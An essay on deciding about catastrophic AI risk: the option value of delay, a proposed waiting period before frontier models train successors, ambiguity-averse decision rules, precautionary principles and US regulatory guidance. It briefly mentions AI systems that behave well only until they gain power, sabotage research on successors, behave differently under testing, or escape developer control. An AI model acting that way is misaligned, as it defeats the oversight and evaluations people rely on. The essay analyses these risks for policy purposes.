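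The first example shows when such trials work. Suppose a trial in a tenth of the market yields 10, risks a loss of 120, and reveals whether the technology is dangerous. The trial is worth 10 − 12 + 90 = 88, which beats deploying everywhere at once. But if even a small trial could cause the full loss of 1,200, it would be worth −10, because the expected loss would be 120 and the benefits only 110. A faulty medical chatbot fits the first case because a trial with 1,000 patients limits how many people it can hurt. But a pathogen that escapes from one laboratory could kill as many people as one that escapes from ten, as in the second case. A small trial would also fail to reveal the danger of an AI system that behaves well only until it gains enough power.

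### What delay costs

Waiting can also do permanent harm, because people may die during the delay from diseases that AI would have cured. If AI halved annual mortality to 0.5%, as in Jones's scenario, delaying it by a year would cause extra deaths equal to 0.5% of the population, or about 40 million people worldwide. If we count only people alive today and treat every death as equal, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least half a percentage point. The required reduction is smaller if most of those who die during the delay are old, because they lose fewer years of life, and smaller still if we count future generations.

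Money spent on safety can also be impossible to recover. Pindyck notes that in climate policy, this is a reason to wait, while lasting damage is a reason to act early. Suppose a safeguard costs 50 and would prevent a loss of 1,200 that otherwise has a 10% chance of happening. Buying it now is worth 0.1 × 1,200 − 50 = 70. If the buyer could first learn whether the danger is real, with no risk in the meantime, waiting would be worth 0.1 × (1,200 − 50) = 115. But if a real danger has a 50% chance of causing the loss before the buyer acts, waiting is worth only 57.5, which is less than buying now.

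Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give a different reason for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). As Jones summarizes their argument, humanity may be in a "time of perils," advanced enough to face high risks but too poor to spend enough on reducing them. Faster growth would shorten this period. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.5% a year, shortening the period from 20 years to ten lowers the total risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect people to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer.

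The argument is strong for risks that recur every year, such as nuclear war, but weaker for risks that come from each new invention. Suppose humanity must build five generations of AI, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6% whether building them takes five years or 20, and rushing could raise it by leaving less time to make each generation safe. AI involves both kinds of risk. Criminals can misuse existing models every year, so getting better defenses sooner reduces the harm, but the risk of losing control comes mainly from building stronger models.

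### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a US law aimed at that second kind of risk. It would apply to companies that build the most capable AI. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to avoid a process in which each model builds the next without people understanding or controlling it.

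Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company has also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.

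The proposal resembles the temporary ban in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because it blocks one especially risky use and leaves others open, so people could learn from those other uses during the wait. It would also give up much less than the one-period delay in the first example, which lost half the benefits. The table uses that example's 10% chance of a 1,200 loss and shows how good the tests must be for waiting to break even.

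| Benefits lost by waiting, out of 200 | Share of dangerous models that tests must catch |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 50 | 48% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 5% |

So a short wait can be worthwhile even if the tests are poor. If the chance of danger were 1% instead of 10%, the tests in the last row would have to catch half of all dangerous models to justify the wait. In either case, the wait would have no option value if the company would go ahead on day 91 whatever the tests found. Amodei's plan would partly address this by letting the government block training or deployment that poses an unacceptable risk.

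Besides testing what a model can do, evaluators would need to find out whether it might sabotage research on its successor or pass on its own flaws, and whether its developers would notice. They would also have to rule out that it behaves well only when the situation looks like a test. Ninety days might be enough to try many known forms of sabotage and see how often the developer's monitoring catches them, but it might be too short to detect a flaw that shows up only in the finished successor.

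Developers could also use the wait to make the model safer. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how people build AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Using the numbers in the last row, lowering the chance of disaster from 10% to 9.6% would roughly offset the loss from waiting, even if the tests found no problems.

Several critics doubt that the proposal would provide enough time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

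| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland assumes the wait applies to every small improvement, and the resulting figures are medians with wide uncertainty. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this is a slight underestimate.

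A 126-day delay that held back all the medical benefits in Jones's scenario would have to lower extinction risk by about 0.17 percentage points to break even. Whether it could depends on how fast safety research advances. Amodei had argued earlier that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new proposals to slowing to 85 km/h.

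The two-period example has no competitors. In reality, a company that waits alone may not keep any option open, because a competitor can take the same irreversible step. Constantin quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law could make them all wait, but it would not bind companies in China, which Amodei says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. A four-month delay would fit within that lead, but a delay of many years would exceed it, so Lifland thinks it would probably require an agreement with China.

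## Decision rules for extreme and uncertain harm

A regulator who cannot wait for better evidence has to decide with the probabilities at hand. Suppose that releasing an AI system gains 10 if the system is safe and loses 400 in a disaster, while holding it back gives 0. The amounts are in units of welfare, so they already reflect how much worse a large loss is than a small one. Experts put the chance of disaster between 0.1% and 5%, with a best guess of 1%. If the chance is p, the expected value of release is

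10 × (1 − p) − 400 × p = 10 − 410p

The expected value is +5.9 at the best guess for p, so a regulator who maximizes expected value releases the system. The expected value reaches zero when p is about 2.4%. The experts' range for p includes values above and below 2.4%, so two regulators who accept the same evidence could make opposite decisions.

### Rules for when the probability is unknown

Maximin, the simplest alternative, ranks options by their worst outcomes. Release could lose 400 and holding back loses nothing, so the regulator holds back. The rule requires only a list of possible outcomes. But the choice would be the same if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion, or if a safe release would gain a million. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of a heart drug that has passed its trials and will probably save thousands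 of lives. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a major long-term danger. Under maximin, the regulator would have to reject the drug.

Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, but it includes the benefits lost through caution. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available in hindsight. Releasing a dangerous system brings a regret of 400, and holding back a safe one brings a regret of 10, so the regulator holds back to keep the largest possible regret as small as it can. If a safe release would gain 500, the regret from holding back would be 500 and the regulator would release.

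Adding an option can change this choice even if the new option ranks last. In the earlier case, where release gains 10 if the system is safe, the regulator might also have a reckless plan that gains 500 if the system is safe and loses 1,000 in a disaster. The best result with a safe system is then 500, so the maximum regret is 500 for holding back, 490 for release and 1,000 for the reckless plan. The regulator now releases the system.

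In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a rule that does use probabilities. The regulator calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the range and ranks the options by their lowest values. The lowest value for release is −10.5, at a 5% chance of disaster, so the regulator again holds back. If the range stopped at 2%, the lowest value would be +1.8 and the regulator would release. The best guess and the number of experts who agree with it don't affect the ranking. One pessimistic expert who extended the range from 2% to 3% would reverse the decision.

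Smooth ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, takes the whole range into account. The regulator judges how likely each probability of disaster in the range is, then averages the resulting expected values, giving extra weight to the bad ones. Suppose there is an 82% chance that the true probability of disaster is 0.1% and an 18% chance that it is 5%, for an average of about 1%. The expected value of release is +9.6 in the first case and −10.5 in the second. A regulator who weights losses and gains equally would approve the release, but one who weights losses more than about four times as heavily as gains would not.

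| Rule | Comparison (release, hold back) | Choice | Information needed | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +5.9, 0 | Release | One probability | How uncertain that probability is |
| Maximin | −400, 0 | Hold back | Possible outcomes | Probabilities and all better outcomes |
| Minimax regret | 400, 10 (regret) | Hold back | Possible outcomes of every option | Probabilities |
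| Maxmin expected utility | −10.5, 0 | Hold back | A range of probabilities | Which values in the range are likelier |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Depends on the weights | Either | The likelihood of each value in the range, and a degree of aversion | Nothing in the range |

### Can a regulator do without a single probability?

Phillips-Robins thinks these alternatives solve a problem that policymakers do not have. People usually justify the alternatives by citing deep uncertainty, or ambiguity, in which nobody can put a number on the probability. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war or the price of copper 20 years later. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King extend this to pandemics, nuclear war and "our subjection to robots," and they think we can only tell stories about these.

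Phillips-Robins calls deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking, following Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had probabilities. Commuters may say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they would stay home if they thought it was more than negligible. The related Dutch book argument shows that someone whose betting odds violate the laws of probability can end up with a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Although a person can refuse to bet, Phillips-Robins points out that a regulator can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a policy.

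Regulators must choose, but their choice reveals too little about the probability they assign to disaster to support this argument. A regulator who releases the system in the example acts as if the chance of disaster were below 2.4%, which could mean 2% or 0.002%. A regulator who holds it back may believe the chance is higher, or may accept 1% as the best guess but be unwilling to stake so much on that guess.

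Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that the second attitude is common. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whether the winning color is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference, because red and black would each need a chance below 50%, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

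Such preferences can lead a person to miss a certain gain. For example, suppose one ticket costs 2 and pays 100 if there is a disaster, and another costs 96 and pays 100 if there isn't. Under maxmin expected utility with the range from 0.1% to 5%, the first ticket is worth 0.1 and the second 95, so a person using this rule would refuse each one if offered separately. Together, the tickets cost 98 and always pay 100. Anyone with a single probability would buy at least one of them. Missing the certain gain is a flaw, but the person with the range has not accepted a certain loss as in the Dutch book, so "incoherent" is too strong a word for such preferences under deep uncertainty.

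Skeptics also doubt that probability estimates produced on demand mean much. Jon Elster notes that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asks who would act on it. Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule conclude that when probabilities are this poor, choosing the option with the best possible outcome is as rational as maximin, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome. Phillips-Robins replies that bad estimates should be improved, and that intuitive caution suffers from the same biases. This reply is persuasive where experts can learn from their mistakes, as weather forecasters do, but less so for a catastrophe that has never happened.

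### Precautionary principles precise enough to test

A precautionary rule gives severe harm more weight than expected loss does, or applies even without a firm probability of harm. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Anyone who maximizes expected value can accept this version. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a much stronger one, under which society should phase out or greatly restrict any activity that has a scientifically plausible way of causing a catastrophe. Under the stronger version, the regulator in the example would hold back even if a safe release gained 1,000.

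The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists versions of the precautionary principle about evidence and procedure, such as reversing the burden of proof, as well as rules for choosing between options. A regulator could reverse the burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that the chance of disaster is below 2.4%. The developer would fail because the experts' range runs up to 5%.

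The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which strong precaution is reasonable, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Gardiner borrowed three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls and added a fourth:

- Decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
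- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
- The threats are realistic, not merely imaginable.

The last two conditions hold in the example if 400 stands for a catastrophe. The first is doubtful, since the experts offer a range and a best guess. The second depends on what the gain of 10 is, because people might give up slightly better entertainment without much regret, but not a treatment for cancer. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply to advanced AI in general, though it may apply to particular uses with modest benefits.

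*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle can capture people's intuitions about extreme and uncertain harms. It argues that a handful of separate practices from navigation capture them better, and that these practices don't fall on a single scale from weak to strong. For example, a ship's captain might slow down in fog, post an extra lookout and stay well clear of rocks, and none of these is a stronger form of another.

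Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* accepts that different settings need different versions of the principle. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, each version combines a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended precaution. The precaution must also be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version must not recommend against its own precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. If three months of testing would remove the danger as well as a permanent ban would, the regulator should choose the tests.

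Cass Sunstein, a law professor who criticizes stronger versions of the precautionary principle, proposed a version limited to catastrophic harm in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He argues that regulators should start from the expected loss and add a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. He keeps maximin for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is much worse than the alternatives, and avoiding it does not cost too much. With a 1% chance of disaster, the regulator in the example should hold back if the margin multiplies the loss by more than about 2.5. The rule requires a best guess and a margin, but Sunstein offers no formula for the margin.

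Simon Grant and John Quiggin justify precaution in a different way, by considering outcomes that nobody has thought of. In the account given by *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), a regulator compares a well-understood option with one that is open to surprises. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone makes the second option look too good. The regulator should choose the safe option if

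weight of unknown outcomes × harm avoided in them > advantage of the risky option in known outcomes

With a weight of 2% on the unknown outcomes, the known advantage of release is 0.98 × 5.9, or 5.8. The regulator should then hold back if release would make the unknown outcomes worse by more than about 290 on average. The argument for holding back is stronger for advanced AI than for an ordinary product, because more of the possible harms are still unimagined. However, nobody can observe the weight or the size of the unknown outcomes, and some of them could be good.

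### When both choices could end in catastrophe

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that it can forbid every option. Phillips-Robins's examples include research on dangerous pathogens, which might stop the next pandemic or start it, and AI, which might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. Suppose that holding back the AI system leaves a 1% chance of a pandemic the system would have prevented, with a loss of 400. The worst outcome is now −400 for both options, so maximin ranks them equally. A rule against anything that could plausibly lead to catastrophe forbids both.

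The other rules still give an answer. Holding back has an expected value of −4, compared with +5.9 for release, so a regulator maximizing expected value would release the system. If the chance of the pandemic also lies between 0.1% and 5%, the lowest expected value is −20 for holding back and −10.5 for release, so a regulator using maxmin expected utility would release it too. The objection therefore defeats rules triggered by any possible catastrophe, but not rules that depend on how likely each one is.

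Defenders of precaution have also narrowed the principle to avoid the problem. Gardiner's fourth condition excludes fanciful threats, so a critic can't block every precaution by inventing a disaster the precaution might cause. Steel's consistency requirement rules out a ban if the version of the principle that recommends it would also forbid it. The regulator might then give the system only to vaccine researchers, if that plausibly avoids both disasters.

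Phillips-Robins answers that any plausibility threshold still requires regulators to estimate probabilities. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable when a 0.001% risk of a leak from a pathogen laboratory is not, and a regulator who can tell these apart has the numbers for a cost-benefit analysis. Phillips-Robins also argues that the precautionary principle can offer little more than "Do something!" when regulators must choose between measures that each lower the risk of a pandemic without removing it. The argument against thresholds goes too far, since judging that a risk is above some level requires less information than estimating it. But the argument about partial measures is right, and choosing between such measures is most of what regulators do.

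*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a way to be cautious without maximin's blindness to everything but the worst case. It distinguishes aversion to ambiguity from risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes more weight even when their probabilities are precise, and argues that risk avoidance is the better basis for precaution. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) has a formula for this. For a choice with two outcomes, it is

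value = worse outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × difference between them

The function r expresses how cautious the person is. If r(x) = x, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r squares the chance, release is worth −400 + 0.99² × 410 = +1.8, and if r cubes it, −2.2. A regulator whose r cubes the chance therefore holds back in the original example, even if the 1% is exact. When holding back carries the pandemic risk, holding back is worth −11.9 to the same regulator, who then prefers release. The formula uses one probability and a degree of caution, and it ignores any doubt about the probability.

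### Cost-benefit analysis with written reasons

Phillips-Robins proposes that US agencies keep calculating costs and benefits for catastrophic risks, but also justify their decisions in words. The written justification would matter most when the result depends on a very low probability of an enormous loss. Agencies would also report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with experts' estimates of those risks and plans for reducing them. They would not dismiss a risk only because its probability fell below an arbitrary level.

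Like Weitzman, Phillips-Robins thinks that any limit on the loss from extinction is arbitrary and can determine the result, so the figures should guide the decision without settling it. Written reasons can at least let others criticize such choices. For the AI system in the example, an agency could report the +5.9 and explain that the decision would change if the chance of disaster were 3%. But Phillips-Robins doesn't say which should prevail when the numbers support release and the written reasons support holding back.

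The federal guidance on such analysis is Circular A-4. The Biden administration revised it in November 2023, but a January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, revoked the revision and restored the September 2003 version. That version calls for formal analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year, and for discount rates of 3% and 7%, whereas the revision recommended 2%. A $400 billion loss in 50 years has a present value of $149 billion at 2% but $14 billion at 7%, so the change of guidance can matter more than a tenfold error in the probability of a distant disaster. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* noted that the matching 2023 guidance on federal spending, Circular A-94, had not yet been withdrawn.

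Agencies also have less reason to do the analysis. In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), former White House analyst Stuart Shapiro describes an October 2025 memo that cuts the review of deregulatory measures from 90 days to 28. The memo also lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom." Shapiro doubts that regulatory cost-benefit analysis can survive inside the executive branch.

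The January 2025 order also requires agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for every new one. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* says this in effect makes agencies compare costs with savings instead of with benefits. Agencies would have to offset the cost of a $1 billion AI safety rule with savings from other rules, whether the rule was likely to prevent a loss of $2 billion or $2 trillion.

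### Break-even analysis

The 2003 circular recommends break-even analysis when an agency can't put a number on an important benefit. Instead of estimating the missing number, the agency works out how large it would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) presents the method as a way for analysts to help with a judgment that still belongs to the president and appointed officials. The draft of the revoked 2023 circular suggested using it for catastrophes when an agency can estimate the damage but not how far a rule would lower its probability. In that case,

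break-even reduction in probability = cost of the rule / loss from the disaster

A rule that costs $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points is enough. Officials need to agree only on whether the rule would lower the probability by more than the break-even amount, not on its exact effect.

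The method settles a decision only when the break-even value lies outside the plausible range. If release in the example broke even at a 10% chance of disaster, every expert would favor it on expected value, and if it broke even at 0.01%, none would. The actual break-even chance of 2.4% lies inside the experts' range, so the regulator knows to ask them whether the chance of disaster exceeds 2.4%, but can't yet settle the decision.

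Break-even analysis still requires a price for the harm. Phillips-Robins cites Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, who put the minimum cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. At that price, a $1 billion rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 600,000. At ten times that price, the required reduction is one in 6 million. No one can judge whether an AI safety rule has an effect that small, and the low threshold may mislead people into assuming that any sensible rule must exceed it.

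### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If a harm is priced high enough, even a far-fetched danger can dominate an expected loss. Posner discusses the suggestion that particle accelerators might create a "strangelet," a form of matter that could collapse the Earth. If that loss is priced at $600 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of it has an expected loss of $600,000, which is small next to the cost of an accelerator. But the price can be far higher if it includes future people. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the benefits of halving human-made catastrophic risks over the next century. Its main case uses a time scale of a million years and no discounting. With a constant population of 8 billion, removing a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction saves 800 expected life-years over a century and 10,000 times as many, or 8 million, over a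 million years.

Two common approaches keep expected value but limit the influence of such cases. One ignores outcomes whose probability is below a threshold. The other uses a bounded utility function, in which welfare can't rise or fall beyond some limit. Pindyck's cap on marginal utility also keeps the loss of welfare finite.

Both methods work well on the St. Petersburg game, in which each possible number of tosses adds one dollar to the average payoff. The game is worth $19 if a player ignores outcomes rarer than one in a million, and $29 if the threshold is one in a billion. If the value of the payoff stops rising at about $1 million, the game is worth $21. People could disagree widely about the threshold and still agree that $1,000 is too much to pay.

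The threshold matters more when tails are fatter. If accidents cost at least $1 million each and their losses have a tail index of 0.8, ignoring losses rarer than one in a million gives a mean of $122 million per accident. Moving the threshold to one in a billion raises the mean to $707 million.

Whether a threshold excludes a risk also depends on how an analyst describes the danger. An analyst could divide a 1% risk of disaster into 100,000 scenarios, each with a one-in-10-million chance, and ignore them all because each falls below the threshold. Bounded utility avoids this problem but makes decisions insensitive to differences between very large harms. Suppose extinction counts as the maximum welfare loss of 1,000 and the death of half of humanity counts as 990. A planner facing the certain death of half of humanity would then prefer a 98.9% chance of extinction with a 1.1% chance of no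 harm, because the expected loss is 989.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that no theory can avoid all such results, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Start with a certain benefit, such as one more year of life. Then offer a trade that lowers the chance of the benefit by 1% but makes the benefit far larger, perhaps ten times or a trillion times, and keep offering similar trades. After 2,000 of them, the chance of getting anything is about one in 500 million. There are three possible responses:

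- A reckless theory approves every trade, so it recommends giving up a sure benefit for a minute chance of an enormous one.
- A timid theory rejects some trade, however much larger the new benefit is, because of a slight drop in probability.
- A non-transitive theory approves each single trade but denies that the last option is better than the first. It allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

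Expected value with unbounded utility is reckless, while bounded utility is timid. Ignoring tiny probabilities is also timid, because at the threshold no increase in the benefit can make up for a small drop in its probability. The argument doesn't show which flaw is least bad, but it does show that a strange result is not enough to reject expected value, since the alternatives have strange results too.

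Phillips-Robins, who gives a similar chain of trades in lives saved, thinks the problem rarely arises in practice because extraordinary claims should get very low probabilities. For example, suppose similar programs save 10 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a rough study estimates that a new one will save a million, give or take a million. The standard formula for combining normally distributed estimates still gives about 10 lives. If the study estimates 10 million lives, give or take 10 million, the combined estimate is slightly lower. But this result depends on assuming a bell curve, which makes a hugely successful program practically impossible before the study is considered. If the benefits of past programs have a fat tail, an estimate of a million lives should be taken much more seriously.

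A 1% risk is too large to count as tiny in this debate. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, proposed ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die on a given day. The risk in the example is 100 times that threshold. Shulman and Thornley's estimates also give the average American a 1% risk of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years. They compare this with the risk of dying in a car accident, which is about a tenth as large. A theory that ignores tiny probabilities gives no reason to spend less on preventing a 1% risk, though doubting their estimate does.

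A single safety measure may reduce the probability of a harm by much less than one percentage point. Such a small reduction isn't necessarily negligible under a threshold rule, because the rule applies to the probability of the outcome. If a measure lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.997%, the reduction still counts because both probabilities are above Buffon's threshold.

### Limits on the probability and size of extreme losses

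Regulators can also set a limit on extreme harm instead of averaging over all harms. The simplest form is

P(loss > x) ≤ q

where x is the harm to avoid and q is the highest acceptable probability. The regulator needs to know how often losses exceed x, but not how large they can get. The limit therefore ignores differences beyond x. A system with a 0.9% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss would satisfy a 1% limit on losses above $1 billion, while one with a 1.1% chance of a $2 billion loss would not.

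California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold for the size of a harm but not for its probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ten separate incidents that each caused $900 million in damage would therefore fall below the damage threshold. The incident must also fall into one of a few categories, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as material, so a developer could call a one-in-1,000 chance immaterial, and the definition would not settle whether the developer was wrong.

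Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the definition of "critical harm" in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. For a model acting with limited human oversight, that bill set the damage threshold at $500 million, half the later figure. If the tail index is 1, halving the threshold doubles the number of events that count.

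Expected shortfall partly corrects for ignoring how bad the worst losses are. It is the average of the losses in the tail, such as the worst 1%. For the Pareto distribution,

expected shortfall = 99th percentile × α/(α − 1), if α is greater than 1

It is infinite when α is 1 or less, as is the ordinary mean. The table uses the earlier example of accidents that happen ten times a year and cost at least $1 million each. The middle column shows the chance of at least one loss above $1 billion in a year, and the last two show the average cost of the worst 1% of accidents under two caps.

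| Tail index α | 99th percentile of losses | Annual chance of a loss above $1 billion | Worst 1%, cap of $1 trillion | Worst 1%, cap of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $22 million | 0.03% | $64 million | $65 million |
| 1.1 | $66 million | 0.5% | $472 million | $565 million |
| 0.8 | $316 million | 3.9% | $6.7 billion | $18.6 billion |

The percentile and the annual chance are the same under either cap, but the expected shortfall differs if the tail is fat enough, as Cirillo and Taleb found with banks' losses. A limit on probability therefore removes the dispute about the cap, but not the dispute about the tail index, because all the figures depend on that index.

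Ambiguity affects limits too. In the release example, the best guess just satisfies a rule that allows at most a 1% chance of disaster, but the upper end of the range breaks it. The regulator still has to decide which probability to use.

A series of frequency limits can be stricter for worse disasters without putting a price on any of them. Under limits that Dutch guidance on chemical plants has used, accidents that kill at least ten people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and those that kill at least 100 no more than once in 10 million years. The acceptable frequency falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. A plant that only just met every limit would have a tail index of 2 and a finite expected number of deaths. If the acceptable frequency fell only tenfold at each step, the index would be 1 and the expected number would be infinite if the size of the population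 did not cap it. Engineers can estimate such frequencies for chemical plants from the failure rates of valves and tanks, but for the AI system in the example, the regulator has only the experts' range, whose upper end is 50 times its lower end.
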